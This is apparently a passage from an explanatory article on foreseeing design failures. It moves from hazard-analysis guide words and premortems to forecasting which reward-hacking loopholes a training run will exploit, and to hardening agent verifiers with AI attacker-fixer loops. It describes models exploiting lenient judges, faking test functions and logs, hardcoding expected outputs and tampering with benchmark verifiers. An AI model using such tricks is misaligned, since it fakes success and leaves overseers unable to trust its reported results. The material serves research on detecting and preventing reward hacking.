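| Part of | One ingredient of the coolant is missing |
| Other than | The pipe carries a different liquid |

For each departure that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it, what it would lead to and what existing equipment would prevent it.

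The guide words are very general, and an experiment in Gettys's laboratory suggests this is an advantage. Students worked on the parking problem until they said they had no more ideas. The experimenters then prompted half of them with general strategies, such as getting more parking without building more spaces, and the other half with a specific example of each, such as painting the lines closer together.

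| Gain after the prompt | General prompts | Specific examples |
|---|---|---|
| New general strategies (out of six) | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| New particular ideas (out of 40) | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Gain in score | 172 | 65 |

Students who received the examples mostly suggested minor variations on them. They already had the knowledge to go further from everyday experience, such as making room for one more book on a crowded shelf, but they rarely extracted the general strategy from the example. Similarly, a designer who uses past surprises as a checklist may hear about the robot that walked on its elbows and check only the elbows. Asking what else can touch the ground is likely to work better.

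Guide words are less suited to failures that cross the boundaries between sections, because the team looks at one departure at a time. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama, which had five emergency cooling systems. Their electrical cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged them all. The designers of the DC-10 airliner failed to realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. A team that studied the cargo door and the control cables separately could describe every fault in each and still miss the connection between them.

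### Premortems

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised, the leader tells the team to imagine that its project has already failed. Everyone spends a few minutes silently writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out. The team uses the combined list to strengthen the plan. Because everyone is assuming the project failed, people can explain why without looking disloyal.

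*Back to the Future*, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, found that people gave longer explanations for an event when they knew for certain that it occurred. Setting the event in the past rather than the future made little difference by itself. A premortem combines certainty with a past setting, and its advocates often say that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Klein attributed this figure to the 1989 study, but the study compared the explanations people gave, including how many reasons they contained, without testing whether the reasons were correct. It therefore supports telling a team to treat failure as certain, but doesn't show that the team will then foresee the real cause.

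There is better evidence for having people write their lists alone and then combining them. In the task of guessing students' majors, one person's list had a 33.5% chance of containing the right answer. The chance was 42.7% for groups of four who talked to each other, and 54% for the combined lists of four people who had worked alone.

Another experiment was designed to keep the benefits of hearing someone else's ideas while removing the social pressure. Two people in separate rooms worked on the parking problem, and each saw the other's ideas on a screen, believing they came from an AI program. These pairs produced 41% more ideas than two people working alone, but most of the extra ideas were small variations, and the pairs' score was only about 7% higher. Pairs who talked face to face did no better than one person. A team running a premortem should therefore finish writing before anyone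 reads their ideas aloud.

Working alone also keeps people from fixing on each other's first explanations. Gettys's group gave participants the history of a young man who had taken over his father's car dealership, and asked them to write a story in which the dealership succeeded or failed because of either his personality or the economy. They then had to write at least five alternatives. People who had started with his personality kept concentrating on it and tended to ignore the economy. They remembered the facts of the case well but stuck with their first interpretation.

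### Proposing a design and then breaking it

Paul Christiano alternates between proposing a way to train an AI system and trying to tell a plausible story in which that method produces a system that works against people's interests. If he finds such a story, he changes the proposal or abandons it and starts again. The story can be unlikely, but it must be specific enough that someone can see how each step follows. This turns a vague worry into a problem that a new design can address.

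Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used this method in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report that divides the work between an imaginary "builder" and "breaker". An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. The builder proposes training the system to answer questions about the vault, using examples where people are sure of the answer. The breaker replies that the system might learn to say whatever a person watching the camera would believe. Its answers would match the honest ones in all the training examples. But if a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the system would say the diamond was safe. More examples of the same kind would not solve the problem, so the builder needs a different idea.

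The method makes somebody responsible for finding the unwelcome option, which should help counter the habit of defending a favourite. It also gives the breaker a much narrower question, such as "How could this particular training method go wrong?" instead of "How could AI go wrong?" But a breaker who has found one good story may keep telling versions of it, as the participants did with the car dealership.

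Another of Gettys's experiments suggests an easy remedy. Participants had to guess what an unknown place was from the clues that it had unusual smells, people stayed only briefly, and it opened only during business hours. They tended to think of restaurants and flower shops if the experimenters first suggested a bakery, and of chemical plants and public toilets if the experimenters first suggested a dump. The experimenters then asked for a place that fitted the clues "for another reason", and the bias almost disappeared among participants who could think of one. A breaker could likewise follow each story with one in which the same design fails for an unrelated reason.

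Taking a break seems to help less. When students returned to the parking problem after a week, they mostly added variations on their earlier ideas. Brief training in analysing shortages, with famine in India as the practice problem, led students to consider a wider range of strategies, such as reducing the number of people who need to park.

### Comparing a bad outcome with a good one

People can find some flaws in a reward function without thinking of any new options. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Bradley Knox and colleagues propose a set of simple checks. In one, the designer compares two trajectories, or complete records of what a car does, that people would agree on how to rank. In one trajectory the car stays parked, and in the other it drives safely until it crashes halfway to its destination. The designer adds up the reward for each, and the reward function is wrong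 if the crash scores higher.

A related check is to find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 50 for a crash, while a parked car gets nothing. Driving then scores higher than parking as long as the car averages more than 50 kilometres between crashes. An ordinary driver covers hundreds of thousands, so this reward function would score driving above parking even for a car that crashes thousands of times as often.

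Knox and colleagues applied their checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Other researchers had designed and used these functions, so the result is direct evidence that the checks find real mistakes. The checks require little imagination because everyone already knows that a car can crash, but comparing known outcomes can't reveal a trajectory that nobody has thought of.

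### Three methods applied to one reward function

Suppose that a company trains a delivery robot to carry a parcel 200 metres along a pavement, with the reward

$$R = 2m + 50d - 30c$$

Here $m$ is the total number of metres the robot moves towards the door, $d$ is 1 if the parcel's electronic tag comes within a metre of the door and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of times the robot's front bumper registers a contact. A trial ends on delivery or after an hour. An ordinary delivery with no collisions scores $400 + 50 = 450$.

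**Guide words.** Three terms and seven guide words give 21 combinations to consider. Applying "reverse" to $m$ means asking what happens when the robot drives backwards. The robot loses no points, because $m$ counts only movement towards the door. A robot that shuttles back and forth at one metre per second covers 1,800 metres towards the door in half the hour and scores 3,600. Applying "part of" to $d$ suggests delivering the tag without the rest of the parcel, and applying "no" to $c$ suggests hitting somebody with the side of the robot, where there is no bumper.

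**Unscored variables.** The formula leaves out the robot's speed and its distance from pedestrians. Moving at top speed makes the robot less likely to run out of time, and passing very close to people lets it avoid detours without losing points, as long as it doesn't touch anyone. The designers should therefore expect it to pass people at top speed with a centimetre to spare. The guide words could also have led to this prediction, but only if somebody had applied them to more than the three terms in the formula.

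**Comparing trajectories.** Suppose a crowd blocks the pavement halfway. In one trajectory, the robot stops and waits until the hour is up, for a score of 200. In the other, it pushes through, hits three people and delivers the parcel, for a score of $450 - 90 = 360$. A sensible owner would prefer the robot to wait, but it could hit up to eight people and still score more by pushing through. The other two methods did not reveal this, because each term measures something reasonable and the mistake is in their relative sizes.

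The designers might raise the penalty for a contact from 30 points to 300. Pushing through the crowd would then score −450, and waiting would score higher. But the gap in the bumper would matter much more, because a robot that turns sideways just before it hits each person would still score 450. The designers would therefore have to go through the methods again after every repair.

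## Predicting which loophole a training run will find first

The designers of the delivery robot now have a list of loopholes. If they can't close them all before training starts, it would help to know which one the robot is likely to find first. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the robot has tried, so knowing how many points each loophole earns isn't enough to predict this.

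A forecast therefore also has to use propensity, which is how often a model produces a given behaviour before the training run begins. Developers can measure this fairly easily in a language model, because they can sample as many answers as they like.

### Multiplying two rates

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems. The verifier, another language model called the judge, accepted or rejected each answer after comparing it with a reference answer. Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Developers can find such flaws by testing the judge, but a flaw affects training only once the model writes something that triggers it.

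Lyu and colleagues combine the two requirements in a measure called exposure. Let $N$ be the number of responses the model writes per training step, $p$ its propensity to produce a pattern, and $f$ the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. Then

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

This is the average number of responses per step that earn reward through the pattern when training starts. Here is an example with invented patterns and numbers, for a model that writes 256 responses per step:

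| Pattern | Share of responses | How often the judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 2% | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Claims to have a proof | 0.5% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Writes only a heading | 1.5% | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The heading has the highest exposure, even though the model repeats the question more often than it uses the heading, and the claim of a proof fools the judge more often than the heading does. A developer who looked at only one of these two rates would pick the wrong pattern.

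### Testing the measure with planted patterns

To test this, the researchers needed a model that produced such patterns, but only 19 of their model's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 families of patterns they were looking for. So before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some of the answers replaced by patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages among three versions of the model, so that every pattern was rare in one version and common in another, while the judges' flaws stayed the same.

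They then measured propensity from 4,000 responses for each combination of version and problem set. They also submitted each pattern to the judge as the answer to 471 problems and measured how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They recorded the exposures before training. Each run lasted 300 steps, and they counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that used it successfully had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

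Across 36 main runs with seven judges, the model exploited a pattern in 12. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six runs, and the one with the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither factor, like the heading in the example.

The judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. One judge classified 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers correctly but accepted "{" on 63% of problems. A related judge classified 93.3% correctly and accepted "{" on only 13%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one.

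The 12 runs started from just three versions of the model, so they are not fully independent. Six further runs each started from a separate version, with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners. In one run, the model claimed to have used "advanced algorithms" in about 2.1% of responses, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time. In 0.6% of responses, it gave an empty explanation of why its answer was correct, and the judge accepted this 90% of the time. The model first exploited the claim about algorithms, which had the higher exposure. In the other five runs, it also exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first.

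Exposure also gives a rough idea of when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, the starting step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, which makes sense if a pattern needs a certain number of rewards to take hold. For the exposure of 3.1 in the example, the fitted formula gives step 89, with a 90% window from about 47 to 166. A developer could use this estimate to decide to watch the first half of the run closely.

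No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Three of those runs were controls without planted patterns, and no loophole took hold in them, even though they used the judge that was easiest to fool. This fits the theory, since the untouched model's exposure to all 14 families together was below 0.03. But the experiment therefore includes no successful prediction of a loophole the model found by itself. If we extend the timing formula to an exposure of 0.03, far outside the range of the data, we get a loophole taking hold around step 10,000. The controls stopped at step 300, so they are weak evidence about a much longer run.

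### Why hard problems gave loopholes an advantage

All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The likely reason is the way the training method, GRPO, uses rewards. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and training compares each answer's reward with those of the other seven. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. If the judge gives each answer 1 or 0 and accepts a fraction $q$ of the group, an accepted answer has the advantage

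$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

| Answers accepted out of eight | Advantage of an accepted answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0 |

A loophole gains more on hard problems, where it may earn the only reward in its group, than on easy ones, where most honest answers earn reward too. An accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Exposure counts rewards without weighting them by advantage, which is why patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold on easy problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

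A model can also find a loophole quickly when the intended task is easy. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that provides tools for training AI models, describes experiments where a small model wrote short texts under rules such as "no commas". The researchers secretly added reward for the word "silver". When the model could earn partial credit on seven rules, half of its texts contained the word after 77 training steps. This took only 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any of the visible reward, which it almost never managed, and 47 steps when only one very easy rule counted.

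The difference is probably that "silver" earned extra reward on top of a perfect text, whereas a judge that only accepts or rejects answers can't give a correct answer more than full marks. Once every text passes the easy rule, only the hidden word distinguishes them. Designers should therefore check whether a loophole offers another way to earn the reward for good work or adds to that reward.

### What happens after a repair

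Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule blocking one pattern, to imitate a developer's patch. Predictions based on exposure, recorded beforehand, were right in three of the four runs, while predictions based only on the judge's errors were right in none. In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the model exploited a different pattern, the same one it had exploited without the patch, so repairing the judge's worst flaw would not have helped in those runs.

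In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that had won before. The model then began exploiting a different pattern, only 10 and 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original runs. This resembles the "nearest unblocked strategy", although the replacement only had to be frequent enough and acceptable to the judge, not similar to the blocked pattern.

The one wrong prediction shows another effect of comparing answers within a group. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the model's answers overall. The pattern was barely better than a typical answer, so training hardly reinforced it.

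The same comparison explains why a model may later move from the first loophole to another. In one of the runs with two planted patterns, the model exploited "{" by step 40 and "Thought process:" by step 50. The judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. When most answers in a group are "{", an answer the judge accepts more often does better than average, so training shifts towards it. Exposure at the start can't predict this shift, because it describes a model that hasn't yet learned to exploit anything.

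### Simulating when hacking takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, asked when hacking would become dominant. They trained models on programming problems whose instructions mentioned a testing function called "run_tests()" without showing it. A model could collect full reward by writing its own version of the function that accepted anything. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

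Their simulator leaves out the model's billions of internal settings. For each training problem it stores only the probabilities that an attempt is correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step it takes the next problems in the planned order, draws attempts at random from these probabilities, and updates them. If $S_t$ stands for all the probabilities at step $t$ and $B_t$ for the attempts just drawn, the update has the form

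$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\,S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones. Both let a reward on one problem change the model's behaviour on other problems. Deng and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from real training runs. The simulator can then try out a plan with a different model, problem order or number of attempts.

A rare hack is more likely to turn up when the model makes more attempts, as in best-of-$n$ sampling. Whether it turns up is partly luck, so two runs of the same plan can go differently. More attempts per problem should bring hacking sooner, and in the real runs they did.

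The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight different plans. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of each plan to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5%, probably because onset varies so much from run to run. Both methods had zero error for one plan, which suggests that hacking never took over and that every run was assigned the final step as its onset. Without that plan, the simulator's average error rises only to about 12.9%. The ten small runs took less computing time than three runs of the larger model.

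Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. They designed candidate orders by hand and trained real models on the four that did best in simulation. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders, and before that point the models also solved slightly more problems without hacking. One of the ordinary orders put the problems most prone to hacking first, which may have made the improvement look larger. Starting with the easiest problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives did.

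When hacking starts later, developers get more useful training before they have to stop. The loophole remains, and they still need a way to recognise the hacks so that they know when to stop.

### Why a more frequent hack can take longer

Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training could take substantially longer to reach onset. This seems to contradict the results on exposure, and also an earlier experiment by Prime Intellect. A model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the researchers secretly rewarded a different word in each run:

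| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.8% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.6% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Even "Tuesday" was in 48% of the stories by step 100. A low starting rate delayed the hack without preventing it.

These findings are compatible because the experiments held different things constant. Prime Intellect changed the word and rewarded it every time it appeared, so only the starting rate could differ. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within a single run, with the same problems, learning rate and number of attempts. Deng and colleagues changed those conditions. Within one run, a model should learn a hack with a propensity of 2% before one with 1%, assuming the verifier accepts both equally often. But a model in another run that makes larger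 adjustments after each step may learn the 1% hack sooner than the first model learns the 2% hack.

Exposure includes one of these conditions, the number of responses per step. It leaves out the order of the problems, the learning rate and how far a reward on one problem affects behaviour on others. On the easy problems, even high exposures led to no hacking, which is further evidence that the starting rate isn't enough to predict it. A developer could therefore use exposure to decide which loophole to repair first, and a simulation to estimate how long a given plan can run before hacking takes over.

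### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Both methods start from behaviour that appears in a sample. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, the model could still produce it as often as about once in 1,300 responses, and a training run of 300 steps draws 76,800 responses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies a similar gap between the small tests that developers run before release and the much larger number of questions that users ask afterwards.

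For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. This probability can be above zero even if every answer in the test looked harmless. They then extrapolate from the riskiest questions. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one question in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$, they assume that

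$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants $C$ and $k$ are estimated from the ten riskiest questions in the test. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose that one question in 100 has at least a 0.0001 probability of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.001 probability. The values of $-\log Q(n)$ are then 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 3.9, so the riskiest of 100,000 questions should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

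When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but not to predict exactly how bad it will be. The method assumes that later questions resemble those in the test, but people trying to misuse a model will change their questions when one fails. Applying the method to a training run would be even harder, because the model changes at every step.

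Another approach is to make the rare behaviour more common, then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. If the altered model writes an answer 100 times as often as the original would, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. They estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples this way.

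This could in principle supply propensities for loopholes too rare to count, but an attempt to do so for reward hacking at first gave estimates that were far too low. EleutherAI started a model's reasoning with text that led towards cheating, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimated rate of hacking was 3 in a billion, while the true rate was about 3 in 10,000. Most early hacks came from innocent reasoning that happened to produce a cheating program, so the samples missed them. An exposure calculated from that estimate would have been about 100,000 times too low.

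The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. In all 16 cases, it correctly predicted whether a kind of hack would later become common. But most of these cases only required distinguishing a model trained on examples of hacking from models trained without them, and EleutherAI trained its models to imitate examples instead of using reinforcement learning.

Developers have also tried forecasting at full scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst error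 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and real use, so better engineering may reduce it.

### Sudden changes in more capable models

Forecasts can also fail because a more capable model does something that a less capable one never did. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. They varied the models' size, and in some cases their training time, sensors or precision of control. With five of the proxies, more capable models earned less true reward, and with four of those five the change was abrupt.

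In one of these cases, a model controlled a car joining a busy motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small models joined the traffic and slowed the others slightly, while larger ones stayed stopped on the slip road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 19 cars are already on the motorway. If the new car joins, all 20 travel at 22 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 19 travel at 25, and the average including the stationary car is 23.75. Staying put therefore gives a higher average speed, even though the new car never completes its journey.

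Nobody could have predicted this from a graph of the small models' results, since both the proxy and the journeys looked fine. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough for safety. The simulator's success in moving from a small model to a larger one doesn't contradict them, because Deng and colleagues sampled the larger model's behaviour before predicting its training, and models of both sizes could use the same loophole. On the motorway, the larger models switched to a different strategy. It is therefore safer to measure propensity in the model that will be trained than to infer it from a smaller one.

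A model's explanations may give earlier warning of hacking. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a model on programming problems with flawed tests. The share of its programs that passed the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the share that passed a complete set of tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a finished program and asked whether it solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what might explain any difference. The quality of the model's replies rose before hacking became frequent, and predicted how soon and how severely it would hack later. This warning comes only after training has begun, and the researchers knew what a good reply would contain because they had planted the flaws themselves.

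### Loopholes missing from the list

Forecasts of this kind cover only the loopholes that someone has decided to count, so a forecaster can get the order and timing of every listed loophole right and still miss an important one that isn't on the list. Lyu and colleagues wrote detectors for 14 known families of patterns, and they warn that larger models may find others. Deng and colleagues' simulator would count a hack outside the definition they used as "something else". Jones and colleagues need a test that recognises the behaviour in an answer.

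This is less of a problem for loopholes that a model would find quickly. In the main runs on exposure, a pattern had to earn reward about 30 times per 4,000 samples for the model to exploit it within 300 steps. A developer who can check answers exactly could read the wrong answers that the judge accepted, and would probably notice such a pattern without having anticipated it. But in longer runs, the model can find patterns too rare to show up in that sample.

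Williams and colleagues search for new kinds of misbehaviour in a separate step, an automated audit of the simulated conversations, before estimating any rates. They found that this audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. A behaviour can go on the list for the next forecast only after such a discovery.

Lists also go out of date. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways. The same model may also change its method when the task changes. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned during training to override the program that checked their answers, but on a different set of programming problems they wrote the expected results of the visible tests into their programs. One model did this in 3% of cases before reinforcement learning and 17% afterwards. A developer who had forecast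 the overriding and watched only for that would have missed the hacking on the new problems.

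## Using other AI models to find loopholes in advance

To forecast loopholes, people have to list them, and they leave out most of the good options. A developer can instead have an AI model attack the verifier before another model is trained or tested on the same task. The developer tells the attacker to earn the reward without doing the work, so from the start it searches for anything the verifier will accept, and nobody has to imagine the loophole first. Somebody still has to recognise the loophole and repair it without spoiling the task.

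Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated all of this in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They wanted today's models to prepare tasks for stronger models that do not exist yet. To imitate that gap, they had one of OpenAI's weaker models, GPT-5.6-Luna, find and repair loopholes, then had stronger models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attack the repaired tasks.

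### How many tasks have loopholes

In a separate audit, three other models tried to exploit loopholes in 1,860 tasks from five collections. In each task, an agent works through a computer's command line, for instance to set up a server or repair a program, and automatic tests decide whether it has succeeded. The three models could not see the tests. They succeeded in exploiting a loophole in 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark for comparing models.

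Many tasks had several unrelated loopholes. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Attackers passed the tests by faking the software packages, the running program or the tool that reports the sizes, so fixing one loophole would have left the others open.

The number of vulnerable tasks is uncertain. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) and *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) report the same number of successful attacks as Zeng and colleagues, 3,632, but count only 331 and 323 vulnerable tasks. For Terminal Bench 2.0, they count 14 and 13 instead of 47. Since the attack totals match, the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted tasks. Bercovich and colleagues shortlisted 395 tasks after more than 40,000 trials, attacked those again and confirmed 331. They also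 published the tasks for others to check, so their figure, about 18%, seems safer to rely on. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 of the benchmark has since revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review.

### The loop, step by step

1. **Separate the verifier.** If the tests run in the agent's own workspace, the agent can tamper with them. Zeng and colleagues move the tests to a fresh, closed-off environment and copy across only the files on a list. To draw up the list, they run a known correct solution and record which files it changes.
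2. **Attack.** Luna gets three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. If an attempt earns the reward, an AI judge decides whether it cheated or really did the work.
3. **Repair.** A second copy of Luna, the fixer, studies the successful attack and changes the tests, the agent's workspace or the list of files.
4. **Check honest solutions.** An AI reviewer looks for tests that the fixer has weakened or hidden. All the stored honest solutions must still pass. Then a fresh copy of Luna, which has seen neither the tests nor a solution, must solve the task. If any check fails, the fixer receives the reason and tries again.
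5. **Repeat.** The attacker starts on the repaired version. The loop normally ends when all three attempts fail, or after 15 rounds.

In one task, the agent had to repair a program that shuts down other programs. The repaired program should send each one a request to stop, wait, and then force any that are still running to stop. The first attack wrote false shutdown messages into the log, so the fixer made the verifier watch the programs themselves. The attacker then rewrote the program that ignored stop requests so that it obeyed them. After the next repair, the attacker started fake programs in place of the originals, and after another it generated replacement scripts that imitated them. The fixer finally made the originals impossible to modify, and the next three attacks failed.

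Each new attack was similar to the one before, much as the argument about unblocked strategies predicts, but in this case the sequence ended. Opus 5, which could read the verifier, had exploited the original task in all three attempts. It failed to exploit the final version in three attempts, and it still solved the task honestly every time. Across Terminal Bench, the loop cost about $1.45 per task in recorded model fees.

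### Why the weaker attacker may read the verifier

A model in training normally sees the task but not the code that grades it. Zeng and colleagues let Luna read that code to make up for its lower ability. Fixing a flaw that Luna finds should also stop a stronger model that would have found the same flaw by guessing.

Zhong and colleagues, who built an earlier version of the loop, give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics chips. The score was the running time of a reference program divided by that of the submitted program, so a model could raise it by speeding up its own program or by slowing down the reference. On one task, a stronger model that could not see the verifier never slowed the reference in 49 attacks, while weaker models that could read the verifier's code did so twice. A model could think of this attack without reading the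 code, but seeing the formula makes it much easier to notice.

Zeng and colleagues also ran their loop without letting Luna read the verifier. Opus 5, attacking without hints, then succeeded in 25.8% of attempts against the final tasks, compared with 12.1% when Luna could read it.

### Results against a stronger model

Opus 5 attacked 102 Terminal Bench tasks under three conditions: with no hints, with descriptions of eight publicly known loopholes, and with the verifier's code. An attack counted as successful if it earned full reward and another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged that Opus 5 had cheated.

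| Share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded | Original tasks | After separation | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with known loopholes described | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack while reading the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separating the verifier stopped most of the publicly known attacks, because they tamper with the system that runs the tests. It hardly helped against an attacker that knew what the tests checked. The full loop did better, but Opus 5 still succeeded in most of its attempts when it could read the code, so the weaker model had made loopholes harder to find without removing most of them.

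The figures per attempt also understate the danger to a training run, because a model in training makes far more attempts at each task. With three attempts per task, Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 17.6% of tasks without hints, and on 71.6% when it could read the verifier's code. A model in training usually can't read that code, but rewards steer it towards whatever the verifier accepts, so the rate without hints may be too low an estimate for a long run.

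The set of 102 included only tasks that Luna could both solve and hack, so it does not represent benchmarks in general. On 155 automatically generated tasks from another collection, SETA, the loop reduced Opus 5's success rate from 90.1% to 35.1% without hints, and from 98.9% to 74.2% with the code.

### Repeated search or a single repair

Attackers could instead collect many loopholes for the fixer to repair together. Zeng and colleagues tested this by gathering up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task before a single repair.

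| Method | Opus 5 without hints | Opus 5 reading the verifier | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Single repair, with checks on honest solutions | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Single repair, without those checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated attack and repair, with checks | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repeated search has an advantage because a repair can itself contain a loophole, which can only be attacked once the repair exists. In one task, both methods added new tests that relied on a comparison tool the submitted program could alter. The loop's attacker exploited this weakness in a later round, and the fixer removed it. The single repair left it in place, and Opus 5 beat that version in all three attempts. However, the loop cost about six times as much per task, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from repetition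 rather than extra computing.

Most of the improvement against attackers without hints came early. Opus 5's success rate was 18.3% after two rounds, 13.1% after five and 12.1% after fifteen. When Opus 5 had access to the code, its success rate was still falling in the last five rounds, from 67.0% after ten to 63.1% after fifteen.

Repeated patching works less well when the basic design is unsound. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, had an automated attacker examine ten popular benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. One round of patches stopped almost all of the original attacks, but when the attacker tried again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of patching brought the share of hackable tasks below 10%, and to zero on two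 of them. The other six benchmarks had riskier designs, such as running the agent and the verifier in the same process, and the attacker could bypass the patches. This supports Zeng and colleagues' decision to separate the verifier first.

### Confirming loopholes by running them

In the audit of 1,860 tasks, an AI judge decided which attacks counted, although people checked 49 of the tasks it had marked as hacked and found no mistakes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), first released in June 2026 and later corrected, relies less on judgement. It covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to repair a bug in real software. Each task comes with a correct repair, so the agent's repair can be compared with it directly.

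The attacker sees the bug report, the relevant tests and the beginning of the correct repair, and proposes up to three wrong repairs that should pass the tests. Rajan runs the tests on them. If a proposed repair passes, a program runs it and the correct repair on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and the task counts as hackable if the results differ.

| | Zeng and colleagues | Rajan |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,860 command-line tasks | 49 software repairs |
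| What the attacker sees | The task | The task, its tests and part of the correct repair |
| How an attack is confirmed | An AI judge reads the record | A program compares it with the correct repair |
| Share of tasks with a loophole | 22% | 22.4% or 57.8%, depending on the attacker |

The two figures of about 22% agree only by chance, because the tasks, the attackers and the definition of a loophole all differ. Rajan's lower figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4 and the higher one from the more recent Sonnet 5.5. Such a rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, so it means little unless the auditor names the attacker.

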